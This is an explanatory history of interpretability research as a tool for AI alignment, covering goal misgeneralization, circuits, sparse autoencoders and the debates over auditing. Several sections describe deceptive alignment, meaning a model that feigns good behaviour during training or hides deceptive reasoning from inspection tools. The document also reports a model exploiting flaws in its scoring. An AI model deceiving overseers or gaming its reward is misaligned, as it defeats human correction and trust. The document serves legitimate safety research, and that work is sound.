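# Interpretability as a route to AI alignment: how optimism rose and retreated, 2018 to 2026

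## What interpretability was meant to do for alignment

Interpretability is the study of how the inner workings of a trained neural network produce its outputs. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. From about 2018, a group of researchers hoped that interpretability could help with alignment. If they could read a network's inner workings, they could check what goals the system was pursuing instead of guessing from its behaviour, and they might even be able to change those goals. By the end of 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind had stopped pursuing the most ambitious version of that idea, while at least one researcher at OpenAI still defended it in public.

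The hope arose because engineers do not write goals into networks directly. They choose a score, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs score well. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) divided alignment into two problems: outer alignment, which is making the score match what the developers want, and inner alignment, which is making the trained network's own objective, if it has one, match the score. Interpretability bears mainly on inner alignment, because that problem lies wholly inside the network.

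### Why good behaviour in training does not settle the goal

Hubinger and colleagues imagined a maze in which every door is red. A network that learns "go to doors" and one that learns "go to red things" get the same score there. Their behavior differs only in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

Two years later Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced the effect in real networks. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent mostly ignored it and ran to the right-hand end as skilfully as before. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but does not pursue the intended goal.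 In another test they trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time. An observer could not have known beforehand, from its training record, whether it had learned to seek yellow things or lines.

Langosco and colleagues infer goals from behaviour by Bayes' rule:

P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal)

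On the training levels, "get the coin" and "run right" predict the same moves, so the first factor on the right is equal for both goals and cancels when they are compared. Even a million perfect runs would leave the odds between the two goals unchanged. Only a level on which they predict different moves can change the odds. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. This is encouraging, but the experimenters already knew which two goals might be confused, and the developers of a general-purpose system would first have to work that out.

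Greater ability does not fix the problem and can make it worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans using a learned model of how the world responds and a learned model of reward. If the reward model is skewed, improving the world model only makes the system better at planning towards the wrong goal.

Tests where a system's own goal and the intended goal call for different behavior also fail if the system behaves well on purpose. Hubinger and colleagues describe an agent that is rewarded in training for reaching corner A but whose own goal is to reach corner B. It has five runs, and training can change it after each of the first two but not after that. If it heads for B at once, training changes its goal and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two runs, it keeps its goal and reaches B in the other three. They called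 this hypothetical case deceptive alignment. It requires a goal that extends across training updates, some understanding of what training selects for, and an expectation that the selection will end. Hubinger and colleagues treated whether deceptive alignment is possible and whether it is likely as separate questions.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" argued that whether a system searches for ways to reach a goal depends on its internal structure. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. The paper considered selecting networks by their internals as well as their scores, but judged such methods infeasible, mainly because the tools for examining those internals were too weak.

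### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed weights, adds up the results and, in a common design, outputs zero if the sum is negative. A layer is a group of neurons that work on the same inputs. Training adjusts the weights, while the activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular input. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, the layers share a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads from it and adds its result to it. *Gears level mental models of transformer interpretability* traces this picture to the first interpretability work at the AI company Anthropic.

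Suppose a residual stream has only two numbers, and at some word it holds (2, 1). The next layer has a single neuron with reading weights (1, −1), so the neuron computes 1×2 + (−1)×1 = 1. Its writing weights are (0, 3), so it adds 1×(0, 3) to the stream, which now holds (2, 4). The activations change with each input, but the weights stay the same. A large language model does this with thousands of numbers and dozens of layers. It also has attention heads, which carry information from one word to another.

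A direction is a fixed weighted sum of the stream's numbers, such as 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. The stream (2, 4) has a value of 0.6×2 + 0.8×4 = 4.4 along this direction, compared with 2.0 for (2, 1).

A feature is a property of the input or of the model's state that the network represents, such as the text being in French. Researchers usually take the network to represent a feature as a direction in its activation space. That direction may not line up with any single neuron, so someone inspecting neurons one at a time can miss it.

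A linear probe is a classifier that researchers fit on labelled examples to read one property from the activations. Here it might output "French" whenever the measure along (0.6, 0.8) exceeds 3. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it, because simple probes pick up correlations. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) stress this limit in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

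A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations while it runs, to change its behaviour. For example, subtracting 3 × (0.6, 0.8) from the activation (2, 4) gives (0.2, 1.6), which reduces the component along (0.6, 0.8) from 4.4 to 1.4. If the model uses that direction to represent French text, its later layers then proceed as though the text were not French.

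### Detecting, verifying and editing a goal

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (November 2019), Evan Hubinger described how he understood Olah's hopes for interpretability. Olah, a leading researcher in the field who then headed the Clarity team at OpenAI, put auditing first. Before release, developers would use every tool they had to check what a network had learned, and start again if they found something dangerous. He also hoped that engineers would come to design networks with an understanding of why they work, and that training could reward how a network reaches an answer as well as the answer itself. His last and least likely hope was for "microscope" systems, which people would extract knowledge from but never allow to act. A later list by Sharkey and colleagues includes monitoring AI systems, modifying them and predicting what they will do. When the concern is that a system has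 the wrong goal, most of these uses reduce to three jobs, which require very different amounts of understanding.

Detecting a bad goal requires the least from interpretability. Investigators can leave most of the network unexplained, because one true discovery is enough and they can check a suspicion by other means. But their method must not depend on luck. Olah's team measured its progress with an auditing game. One researcher tampers with a network, for instance by making it label any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle, and another has to find the change using only interpretability tools.

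Verifying that no bad goal is present is much harder, because the claim covers the whole network. The 2022 essay *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* distinguishes best-case transparency, the ability to pick some component and understand it, from worst-case transparency, the ability to establish whether a given thing exists anywhere in the model. Suppose, for illustration, that one network in ten has a bad goal, and that a tool detects 60 percent of bad goals and never raises a false alarm. A hit would prove that the network has a bad goal, but a clean result would lower the probability only from 10 percent to about 4 percent. To lower it to one in a thousand, the tool would have to miss fewer than one bad goal in a hundred, and someone would have to know that its miss rate was that low.

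That would be hard to know about a deceptive network. The essay warns that such a network might compute anything related to deception only rarely, or in parts the tools do not reach. The 2019 analysis by Hubinger and colleagues implies a subtler problem. A deceptive network has to model accurately what its training rewards, as part of its knowledge of the world, even though its own goal is different. Finding the intended goal in the activations with a probe therefore does not show that the network pursues it.

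Editing the goal, or retargeting, means changing what a system pursues by altering an internal goal representation while leaving its other abilities alone. It requires understanding less of the network than verification does, but more precisely than detection does. The editor has to find the representation that governs the network's choices and write the new goal in the same format, but doesn't need to understand most of the rest. This assumes that a single such representation exists. Hubinger and colleagues did not claim that every network searches with an explicit objective, and Langosco and colleagues found that two parts of their CoinRun agent, the actor that chooses moves and the critic that estimates future reward, had learned different proxies for the coin.

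Anyone who edits a goal will also want to verify that the edit worked. One shortcut is to train the network until the tools no longer find the bad goal. The essay on the tech tree gives the example of a model that cares about gold coins. Unless the tools keep working under this training, the model may still care about gold coins afterward without appearing to.

### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

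Ambitious interpretability aims to explain all or nearly all of a network's computation. Pragmatic interpretability uses whatever partial understanding helps with a specific safety task, and its practitioners judge it by results on that task. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal, which is broad enough to cover both approaches.

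*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, written by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team in a personal capacity, gives two reasons for ambition. First, outward behaviour often cannot distinguish between rival hypotheses, much as a programmer learns less from printing stray values than from stepping through the code with a debugger. Second, people who know why a safety method works can better judge whether it will carry over to future systems. The essay argues that progress can be measured, for example by replacing a network's activations with those that an explanation predicts and seeing how far performance drops. Every existing technique scores zero by the strictest measures available, which the essay treats as room to improve.

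One commenter on the essay replied that no human mind could hold all the detail of such a system, and that anyone who settles for a well-supported partial answer might as well call the work pragmatic. This objection blurs the line between pragmatic and more ambitious work, but the two still differ on how to measure progress.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind argues that researchers should start with a proxy task, which is a measurable task on today's models that stands in for a safety goal on future ones. They should try the simplest methods first and use elaborate ones only when those fail. The team would also judge ambitious work by what it achieves on tasks rather than by how closely an explanation approximates the network. It concedes that proxies can mislead, since a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could pass its test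 perfectly and still miss strategic deception.

The pragmatic approach suits detection well, and also editing when there is a clear test of the result. The ambitious approach is hardest to replace for verification, because a claim about an entire network seems to require something close to an explanation of the entire network. But the tech tree essay suggests that training networks to be transparent throughout may be easier than working through them piece by piece.

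### What each kind of evidence can show

Olah's case for auditing, John Wentworth's 2022 proposal to retarget a network's internal search, and the 2023 critique *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* are all arguments. Such arguments can show that a tool would help if it existed, or that a plan has a gap, but not that anyone can build the tool.

A case study shows that people can understand, or at least name, some parts of a network, but it gives little evidence about what share of the network is like those parts. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* and *Zoom In* presented case studies of image networks, and Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) presented them for small language models. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* and *Scaling Monosemanticity* used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum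 of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Much remains unexplained, even in models with fewer than 1,500 parameters, such as those in the 2026 collection *AlgZoo*.

In an intervention, researchers change something inside a network and watch how it behaves, as Alex Turner and colleagues did with a maze-solving network. A successful intervention shows that the altered part affects the behaviour, though possibly for a different reason than the one proposed. In a comparison, researchers test a new method against a baseline. This can show that the new method was unnecessary for that task, as Google DeepMind's team reported for several uses of sparse autoencoders.

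Audits come closest to what interpretability was meant to do for alignment. Marks and colleagues had investigators search a model for a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into it, so there was a known answer to check against. Their result applies to goals that arise by accident only as far as those goals resemble planted ones. Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release involved a real product, but there was no known answer to check the results against.

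| Date | Turning point |
|---|---|
| March 2018 | *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* |
| November 2019 | *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* |
| March 2020 | *Zoom In* |
| December 2021 | Transformer circuits framework, Anthropic |
| August 2022 | Retargeting proposal, Wentworth |
| March 2023 | Maze-solving network, Turner and colleagues |
| August 2023 | *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* |
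| October 2023 | *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic |
| May 2024 | *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic |
| March 2025 | Blind audit, Marks and colleagues |
| March 2025 | Sparse autoencoder comparisons, Google DeepMind |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 pre-release steering, Anthropic |
| Around 1 December 2025 | *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind |
| December 2025 | *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* |
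| January 2026 | *AlgZoo* |

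## The arguments that understanding would bring safety, and the first replies

Evan Hubinger published *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* on 1 November 2019, when Olah's team at OpenAI was still working mainly on networks that classify images. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Hubinger warned that the post was his own interpretation, though it followed long exchanges with Olah. Olah commented on the post that he found it "pretty accurate", and he credited much of what was new in it to colleagues and a wider group of researchers around *Distill*, the online journal he had founded.

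### Four routes from understanding to safety

Olah put the most weight on auditing. Hubinger likened it to a mulligan, a free second shot in golf. Developers inspect a trained model and, if it has learned a dangerous stand-in for the intended goal, discard it and train another. He added that the model must not be trying to deceive the inspectors' tools. Such an audit might have caught the CoinRun agent that ran to the right instead of to the coin. It would be much less likely to catch the deceptive alignment that Hubinger and colleagues had described the same year.

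The next argument was that understanding networks would let researchers design them deliberately. Most researchers improve networks by trying changes and keeping whatever scores better. In the comments, Olah estimated that such an experiment yields one or two bits of information, essentially whether the score rose or fell, whereas someone who understood the resulting network could learn far more from it. His example was InceptionV1, an image classifier in which the neurons that detect three-dimensional curvature form in one place, so anyone who wanted better curvature detection would know where to add more neurons. He admitted that someone else had meanwhile added layers at random, tried a dozen other changes and got much better results.

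Olah accepted that design based on understanding would also speed up AI if it beat automated search, though by a more careful method. If it did not, auditing would still be worth having. Raemon, a commenter, worried that engineers might understand enough to build general intelligence but too little to make it safe. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replied that this worry needs a more complicated model of the world than the claim that people who understand their systems are more likely to get what they intend.

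Interpretability could also let developers give feedback on a model's reasoning. Ordinary training adjusts a network to reduce a penalty on its outputs, and this route adds a penalty on the way it reached them:

total penalty = output penalty + λ × process penalty

An interpretability tool supplies the process penalty, and λ sets its weight. Teachers do something similar when they mark pupils' working as well as their answers. Olah and his co-authors had themselves warned, in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, that a network trained this way might learn only to look right when examined with the tool. Wei Dai, another commenter, thought that correcting a network's reasoning in small steps was a very inefficient way to program.

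Olah thought microscope AI, a term Nick Cammarata coined, was the route least likely to work. Researchers would train a model only to predict data, then act themselves on whatever knowledge they found inside it. Steven Byrnes argued in the comments that this would be safer because such a model never computes the effects of its outputs, and so cannot choose them to manipulate people. Another commenter, Ofer, pointed out that the training itself would also have to be safe. Olah agreed that agents would probably outcompete microscopes. He thought microscopes had a chance only if the research community turned away from agents or the leading group of developers had a long lead over the next.

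Board games were an early test of the microscope idea. Daniel Filan, who reviewed the post about a year later, noted that go players had changed their openings after watching strong programs play, but he knew of no new go knowledge gained by looking inside one. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie made the same point about chess in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* in August 2023. Researchers who examined AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, had searched its activations only for concepts that people already knew. Segerie also argued that nobody needs a microscope to find knowledge that is already written down, and that a system probably has to experiment to discover new knowledge, which makes it an agent.

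He later accepted a partial counterexample. Schut and colleagues (2023) extracted unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero's internals and taught them to skilled chess players, who found them useful. The counterexample is only partial because AlphaZero learned by playing, which makes it an agent that people examined afterwards rather than the passive microscope Olah had in mind.

### How readable stronger models would be

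All these routes depend on people being able to read models much stronger than those of 2019. In Olah's view, very simple models are easy to read, but somewhat larger ones are hard. He theorized that the larger ones lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use confused substitutes. He thought stronger models become clearer again, and he had found InceptionV1 easier to read than the weaker AlexNet. He expected the improvement to last until about human level, after which a model's concepts would stay crisp but become increasingly alien.

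How much this helps depends on takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. If takeoff is continuous, developers will have some time with capable models they can still interpret, and can use it to prepare for the next ones. If it is abrupt, the first really dangerous system may already be too advanced to interpret. Hubinger guessed that overseers with AI assistance could keep interpreting models for longer.

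Filan thought the evidence for the curve was weak. Better image classifiers did seem to use more human concepts, but nobody could yet explain in detail how the networks built them. Even a concept that is simple to the mind using it can be hard to recover from outside. Neuroscientists, for example, cannot identify people's concepts from the wiring of their brains.

For Olah, success would mean turning a network into code people can read, a kind of reverse compilation, though the code might be as long as the Linux kernel. Wei Dai asked how exact the translation had to be. Gabriel Goh, a member of Olah's team, answered that the readable version should be able to replace the original with no effect on final accuracy, and that the team was not interested in readable approximations. This standard is demanding, but researchers can measure whether they have met it. Ben Pace doubted that meeting it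 would be enough, since programmers find it very hard to secure a code base that nobody designed to be secure.

People usually told Olah that his methods would fail on some other kind of model, such as language models, very large models or models that plan. He thought this was reasonable, but recalled that in 2013 many people had thought it impossible to understand vision models. He also said that the beauty of the partial answers probably motivated him more than optimism did.

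### From four routes to nineteen

In *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022), Neel Nanda, then at Anthropic, collected 19 arguments for how interpretability might reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. Several were narrower versions of arguments in Hubinger's post. Auditing, for instance, became separate entries for checking a finished model, looking only for signs of deception, and watching a model while it trains. The list also included new arguments that interpretability might give regulators something to enforce, help rival developers trust one another, produce examples of misalignment that would persuade sceptics, or speed up all other alignment research.

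A small discussion group rated that last idea highest, microscope AI seventeenth, and trust between developers lowest. Nanda wrote the list in one to three hours and told readers not to take the ratings seriously, so the list is better evidence of how many hopes people had for the field than of how good any of them was.

The group disagreed about when to use the tools. Nanda wanted to use them on finished models. He reasoned that training gives a model no feedback on how it represents its thoughts internally, so even a model whose outputs hide its deception perfectly may never have learned to hide it from an interpretability tool. If developers build the tool into training, he thought, training may make the tool unreliable. Others wanted to use the tools during training. They thought a skilled deceiver might learn to avoid incriminating thoughts, but that it would have to start as a clumsy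 one, which the tools could catch.

Shah, in comments on the longlist, was also more excited about using the tools in training than about auditing finished models, though he did not think anyone had to choose between them. He argued that there was no strong explanation of how an audit would save the world. If the model is safe, the developer could have skipped the audit, and if it is dangerous, the developer holds it back and a less careful rival releases something similar.

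Charlie Steiner, whom Segerie quotes alongside Shah, objected to the mulligan itself, because developers who do not understand what went wrong will probably get the same fault when they retrain. Suppose that a recipe always produces a faulty model and that an audit has an independent 80 percent chance of catching each one. A developer who keeps rerunning the recipe has about a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of passing a faulty model within five attempts. An audit therefore has to both detect the fault and give developers enough information about it to change the recipe.

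### Objections of principle

By 2023 many newcomers were choosing interpretability before they had decided what it was for. Segerie counted 14 interpretability projects among the 16 final projects that June at ARENA, a training programme for people entering AI safety. An organiser replied that the projects were meant to teach engineering skills. That summer, in the exercise behind *Impact stories for model internals* (2023), researchers who were already excited about interpretability were asked to work out exactly what they were aiming for.

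Segerie's essay reviewed Nanda's list and rejected most of it. Some of his objections were conceptual, and no experiment on the models of the day could have settled them. One was to enumerative safety, the idea that researchers could list every feature in a model and check for dangerous ones. Segerie argued that no single feature is dangerous in itself. A feature that responds to pictures of guns may be part of a dangerous model or of one that is merely good at recognising guns. Similarly, deception may arise from how harmless parts interact with each other and with the outside world.

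Segerie also quoted an earlier objection from Hubinger. A deceptive model need not be thinking about deception when it is inspected, just as a factory cleaning robot doesn't need a plan for finding itself in a jungle. The model may have concluded that pleasing an overseer is a good way to gain influence, and may make other plans only once there is no overseer. A search for deceptive thoughts before then would find none.

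Segerie's broadest complaint was that interpretability reinforces the idea that companies must build dangerous systems and then align them, when they should not build them at all. Shah answered that this and several of the other objections would count against almost any work on building aligned models. Richard Ngo, another researcher, rejected judging new science by its foreseeable uses, because nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was. Segerie replied that this argument proves too much, which seems right, since it would justify any basic research and doesn't help decide how many people should do it. Ngo did agree that junior researchers were probably giving interpretability too much weight.

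Abram Demski read the essay to see whether it would talk him out of interpretability work, and it mostly didn't. He agreed with its attack on enumerative safety, but thought much of the rest amounted to a complaint that existing work was unimpressive, which he saw as a reason to do better work. He favoured retargeting, which Segerie had called promising and barely criticised. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a later reply, similarly placed the burden of proof on blanket critiques, which it said have to show that interpretability would bring no noticeable gain in safety in the vast majority of plausible futures.

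### Predictions that evidence could test

Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, had asked the more practical question of whether the tools helped engineers. He raised it in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series of posts that he discussed on Filan's podcast in May 2023 (Filan 2023). He had also worked on a benchmark that tests whether the tools can find trojans, which are faults deliberately hidden in a network. In Segerie's summary, Casper's complaints were that researchers chose flattering examples, stayed with toy problems, relied too heavily on human effort and rarely combined their methods. Nobody had publicly reported using an interpretability technique in a leading product such as ChatGPT. Casper also objected to judging interpretability more leniently than rival methods. Researchers had recently found attacks that worked on many chatbots without interpreting the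 models' internals, and Segerie suspected that the same result would have caused far more excitement if it had come from interpretability.

These claims are about what tools can do, so later work could confirm or refute them. Segerie also predicted that if DeepMind ever announced that it had found deception in a language model, it would have found it mostly through ordinary prompting. He put the chance that early human-level systems would have to reason largely in readable English at about 60 percent, while Fabien Roger, who had proposed the idea, put it at 20 percent. If they did reason this way, people could monitor the text and would have less need to look inside the systems. One researcher whom the essay had quoted on deception objected that a model need not write its deception down legibly, and thought the alternatives to interpretability were even harder.

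Segerie's example of a useful safety researcher was Dan Hendrycks, who worked on benchmarks, newsletters and policy and did no interpretability research. Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott later argued against the field in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025).

Ryan Greenblatt largely shared the pessimism about explaining networks from the bottom up. He said he would change his mind if researchers could pick almost any part of a model at random and explain it so well that a system built from such explanations would perform as well as a model trained with 90 percent of the original's compute. Published explanations fell far short of that standard, even for hand-picked parts. He estimated that fully explaining a trillion-parameter model would take at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. He thought methods that start from a model's high-level behaviour could be useful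 while explaining much less.

Shah took a different lesson from the criticism. He wanted interpretability researchers to attempt practical tasks even where simpler methods would do better, because someone who has misunderstood a model will fail at the task and discover the mistake.

Around the start of 2025 Segerie graded his own essay, attaching a rough probability that each claim had been right.

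| Claim in August 2023 | Segerie's later grade |
|---|---|
| Simpler methods will usually do a practical job better | Unsure (30–70%), leaning towards right for the present |
| Interpretability does not predict what future systems will be like | Right (over 90%) |
| Auditing for deception with interpretability is out of reach | Unsure (30–70%); "out of reach" was a little too strong |
| Models will reason in largely readable English | Probably right (70–90%) |
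| Useful interpretability results will be too dangerous to publish | Wrong (under 10%) |

He was assessing his own work, but his assessment was not entirely favorable. Sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected, and he said he had been too confident. He still could not name one case, outside toy problems, where explaining a model's mechanisms had done a practical job better than the standard techniques.

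A commenter on Segerie's essay went further and called the claim about deception out of date. The commenter cited 2025 work by OpenAI researchers on a version of GPT-4o that had learned to exploit flaws in its scoring. The model showed no misalignment on their main behavioural test, but a sparse autoencoder latent that they associated with a toxic persona was more active than in the original model. The autoencoder had detected a change that the test missed, though exploiting flaws in scoring still falls short of hiding a long-term goal.

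## Reverse-engineered circuits as case studies

Olah's optimism in 2019 came largely from examining image classifiers one neuron at a time, mainly with feature visualisation. A researcher picks a neuron, starts with an image of random noise, and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the neuron's activation. Everything in the finished image is there because it raised the activation. A photograph of a dog that activates the neuron is weaker evidence of what the neuron responds to, because it shows ears, fur, grass and a collar together, and any of them could be the cause.

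Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, combined these pictures with attribution, an estimate of how much each neuron contributed to an answer:

contribution ≈ activation × rate at which the output rises with that activation

If a neuron's activation is 3 and each extra unit adds 0.2 to the score for "Labrador retriever", the neuron contributes about 0.6 to that score. With both tools, a viewer could see that a network had labelled a photograph a Labrador partly because of a floppy-ear neuron, and which part of the photograph had activated that neuron. The article acknowledged that many attribution methods were unreliable, that going through all the neurons with small effects would take hours, and that some neurons responded to mixtures of things, such as cats and cars.

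### Three claims, and a circuit for curves

Two years later, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims about neural networks in *Zoom In*. The first was that features are the basic units of a network, which correspond to directions (often single neurons) and can be studied rigorously. The second was that weights connect features into circuits, which can also be studied rigorously. The third, universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different models trained on different tasks. They called the claims speculative and compared them to Theodor Schwann's three claims of 1839 about cells, the third of which was badly wrong.

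Their best example was a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, which has around 10,000 neurons. These neurons respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to a different orientation. They get most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. The weights from one earlier detector to one later detector form a 5×5 grid, with one weight for each position in a small patch of the image. When the two detectors respond to the same orientation, the large positive weights lie along a curve of that orientation. Earlier detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same curve.

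Suppose the curve crosses five cells of the grid, and in each cell the later neuron's weight is +1 for the matching early detector and −1 for the opposite one. A full matching curve gives the later neuron a total input of 5, and a fragment that crosses three cells gives 3. A curve that bends the other way gives −5, so the neuron outputs zero.

Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Feature visualisation produced curves, and the photographs that activated the neurons most contained curves. Artificial curves activated them at the expected angles, while straight lines and sharp corners did not strongly activate them. As the researchers rotated an image, one neuron's activation fell and its neighbour's in the family rose. The researchers could read a method for finding curves from the weights, and later neurons used the results to detect circles and spirals.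 Finally, they set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, and it behaved much like the original. This last test is probably the most convincing, because a wrong account of the mechanism would be unlikely to produce a working copy. However, the researchers could not explain many of the smaller weights or rule out that something else occasionally activated the neurons.

The evidence for universality was weaker, and Olah and colleagues called it anecdotal. They had found curve detectors in four well-known image networks but had not systematically compared whole circuits. If universality was false, researchers could still study circuits but might have to start again with each important model.

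### Polysemantic neurons

*Zoom In* also described the obstacle that stopped researchers from reading networks neuron by neuron. One neuron in a middle layer of InceptionV1 detects cars by combining window detectors at the top of its image patch with wheel detectors at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, rather than keeping a neuron for cars alone. This arrangement is known as superposition.

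A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. One such neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualisation produced images of whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, so the neuron was not picking up a subtle property shared by cats and cars.

Polysemantic neurons, which have several unrelated meanings, make a network's weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can tell from the weight alone which ones matter. Olah and colleagues hoped to "unfold" networks into pure features or to train networks without polysemantic neurons. The problem was worse in language models, where neurons with one clear meaning are rarer, and this is partly why early circuit work on those models concentrated on attention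 heads.

### Circuits in language models

Anthropic's 2021 framework for transformer circuits focused on attention-only models with two layers. Because each attention head adds its output to the residual stream, researchers can treat the model's final scores as a sum and calculate how much each head contributed directly. They can also separate a head's weights into those that determine which earlier words it reads and those that determine what it copies from them.

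The best-known circuit of this kind continues repeated sequences. Suppose a text contains "Pavel Novik", and "Pavel" appears again later. For simplicity, assume each name is one token, the unit of text a model processes.

1. At the first "Novik", a head in the first layer writes into the residual stream that the previous token was "Pavel".
2. At the second "Pavel", a head in the second layer looks for positions that carry this record, and finds "Novik".
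3. The second head copies "Novik" to the output, which raises its score as the next token.

The second head is called an induction head. In 2022 Anthropic researchers removed induction heads from models and found that the models became worse at using earlier text to predict later text, which was one of six lines of evidence they offered. Removing a head can show that it matters, but not that these three steps are all it does.

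In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 117 million parameters and 144 attention heads, on unfinished sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. The model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one in 99.3 percent of 100,000 examples.

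They traced most of this behaviour to 26 heads of seven types. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has already appeared. Heads at the final word, "to", use that signal to steer a third group, the name movers, away from both Johns. The name movers then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. To find each link, the researchers replaced one head's signal along one route with its value from a sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how much the output score for "Mary" fell relative to "John".

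They then tested the circuit as a whole by replacing every head outside it with its average activation on sentences with unrelated names. They set three standards: the circuit should do the task as well as the full model (faithfulness), include everything the model uses for it (completeness) and contain nothing irrelevant (minimality). The circuit did much better than a simpler one they used for comparison, but failed the hardest tests. When they disabled the name movers, backup heads that normally did little took over, so removing a part can make it look less important than it is. They also left the neuron layers (MLPs) largely unexplained, although the model could not do the task without them.

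In 2022, Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum gave a more complete explanation of a much smaller system, a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition. The task was to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. Clock arithmetic works the same way with 12. On a clock face, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees. These angles add up to 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or 2 on the clock. Dividing 9 + 5 = 14 by 12 also leaves a remainder of 2.

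The network had learned a version of this. It represented each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is a frequency that makes the wave repeat after 113 steps, and combined two numbers using a school identity:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

The model then scored each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct remainder. It added the scores from several frequencies, which widened the gap between the correct answer and the others. When Nanda and Lieberum set the activity at those frequencies to zero, the model's errors rose sharply. Removing other frequencies at random had no effect.

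### Causal scrubbing

These projects used different tests, which made it hard to compare their explanations. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed a common test. Researchers first state what information each part of a network carries. They then replace each part's activation with its activation on another input that should be equivalent if their explanation is right. For example, if the first induction step carries only "the previous token was Pavel", an activation from any other text in which the previous token was "Pavel" should work equally well. Researchers make all the permitted swaps at once and measure how much of the model's performance remains.

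Redwood applied it to a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance, scoring each explanation by how much of the gap between scrambled answers and normal performance it recovered:

share recovered = (scrambled loss − loss after swaps) / (scrambled loss − normal loss)

Two partial versions of the explanation recovered 88 and 84 percent of the loss, a measure of error, but the full version recovered only 72 percent. More specific claims allow more swaps, so they can fail in more ways.

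The standard account of induction did worse. In a two-layer, attention-only model, it recovered 35 percent of performance on text where induction was likely to help. The team raised this to 86 percent by letting the head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, allowing information to travel by extra routes, and treating three first-layer heads as special cases. The standard account was broadly right, but it left out much of what the model was doing.

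Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later wrote that the project's main contribution was its negative results, including mediocre ones for the indirect-object circuit. These results led the team to abandon interpretability a few months later, though he thought the results had little influence on other researchers. But the modular-addition explanation held up quite well when another researcher checked it with a version of the same method.

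A score of 72 percent is hard to judge because the missing part might be a collection of minor details or the part that matters for safety. In another comment, posted a few months after publication, one author regretted assuming that they knew how to interpret such numbers. The author suggested testing explanations by using them, for instance to construct inputs that make the model fail. Causal scrubbing can also be too lenient. It cannot distinguish between two features that always occur together in the data, and an explanation can score higher by leaving out heads that work against the right answer.

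Later work found other kinds of problems. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* ran formal statistical tests on several published circuits and found that two of them could lose 20 percent of their connections with little effect on how well they approximated the model. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) argued that most interpretability studies still used ad hoc evaluations.

### Multiple choice in a 70-billion-parameter model

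Another doubt was whether circuit analysis would work on a large model. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried it on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. They studied how it answers multiple-choice exam questions. The 7-billion-parameter version chose the right letter 26 percent of the time, barely better than chance, while the full model managed 68 percent. The researchers tried to explain only how Chinchilla got from the right answer to its letter, not how it worked out which answer was right.

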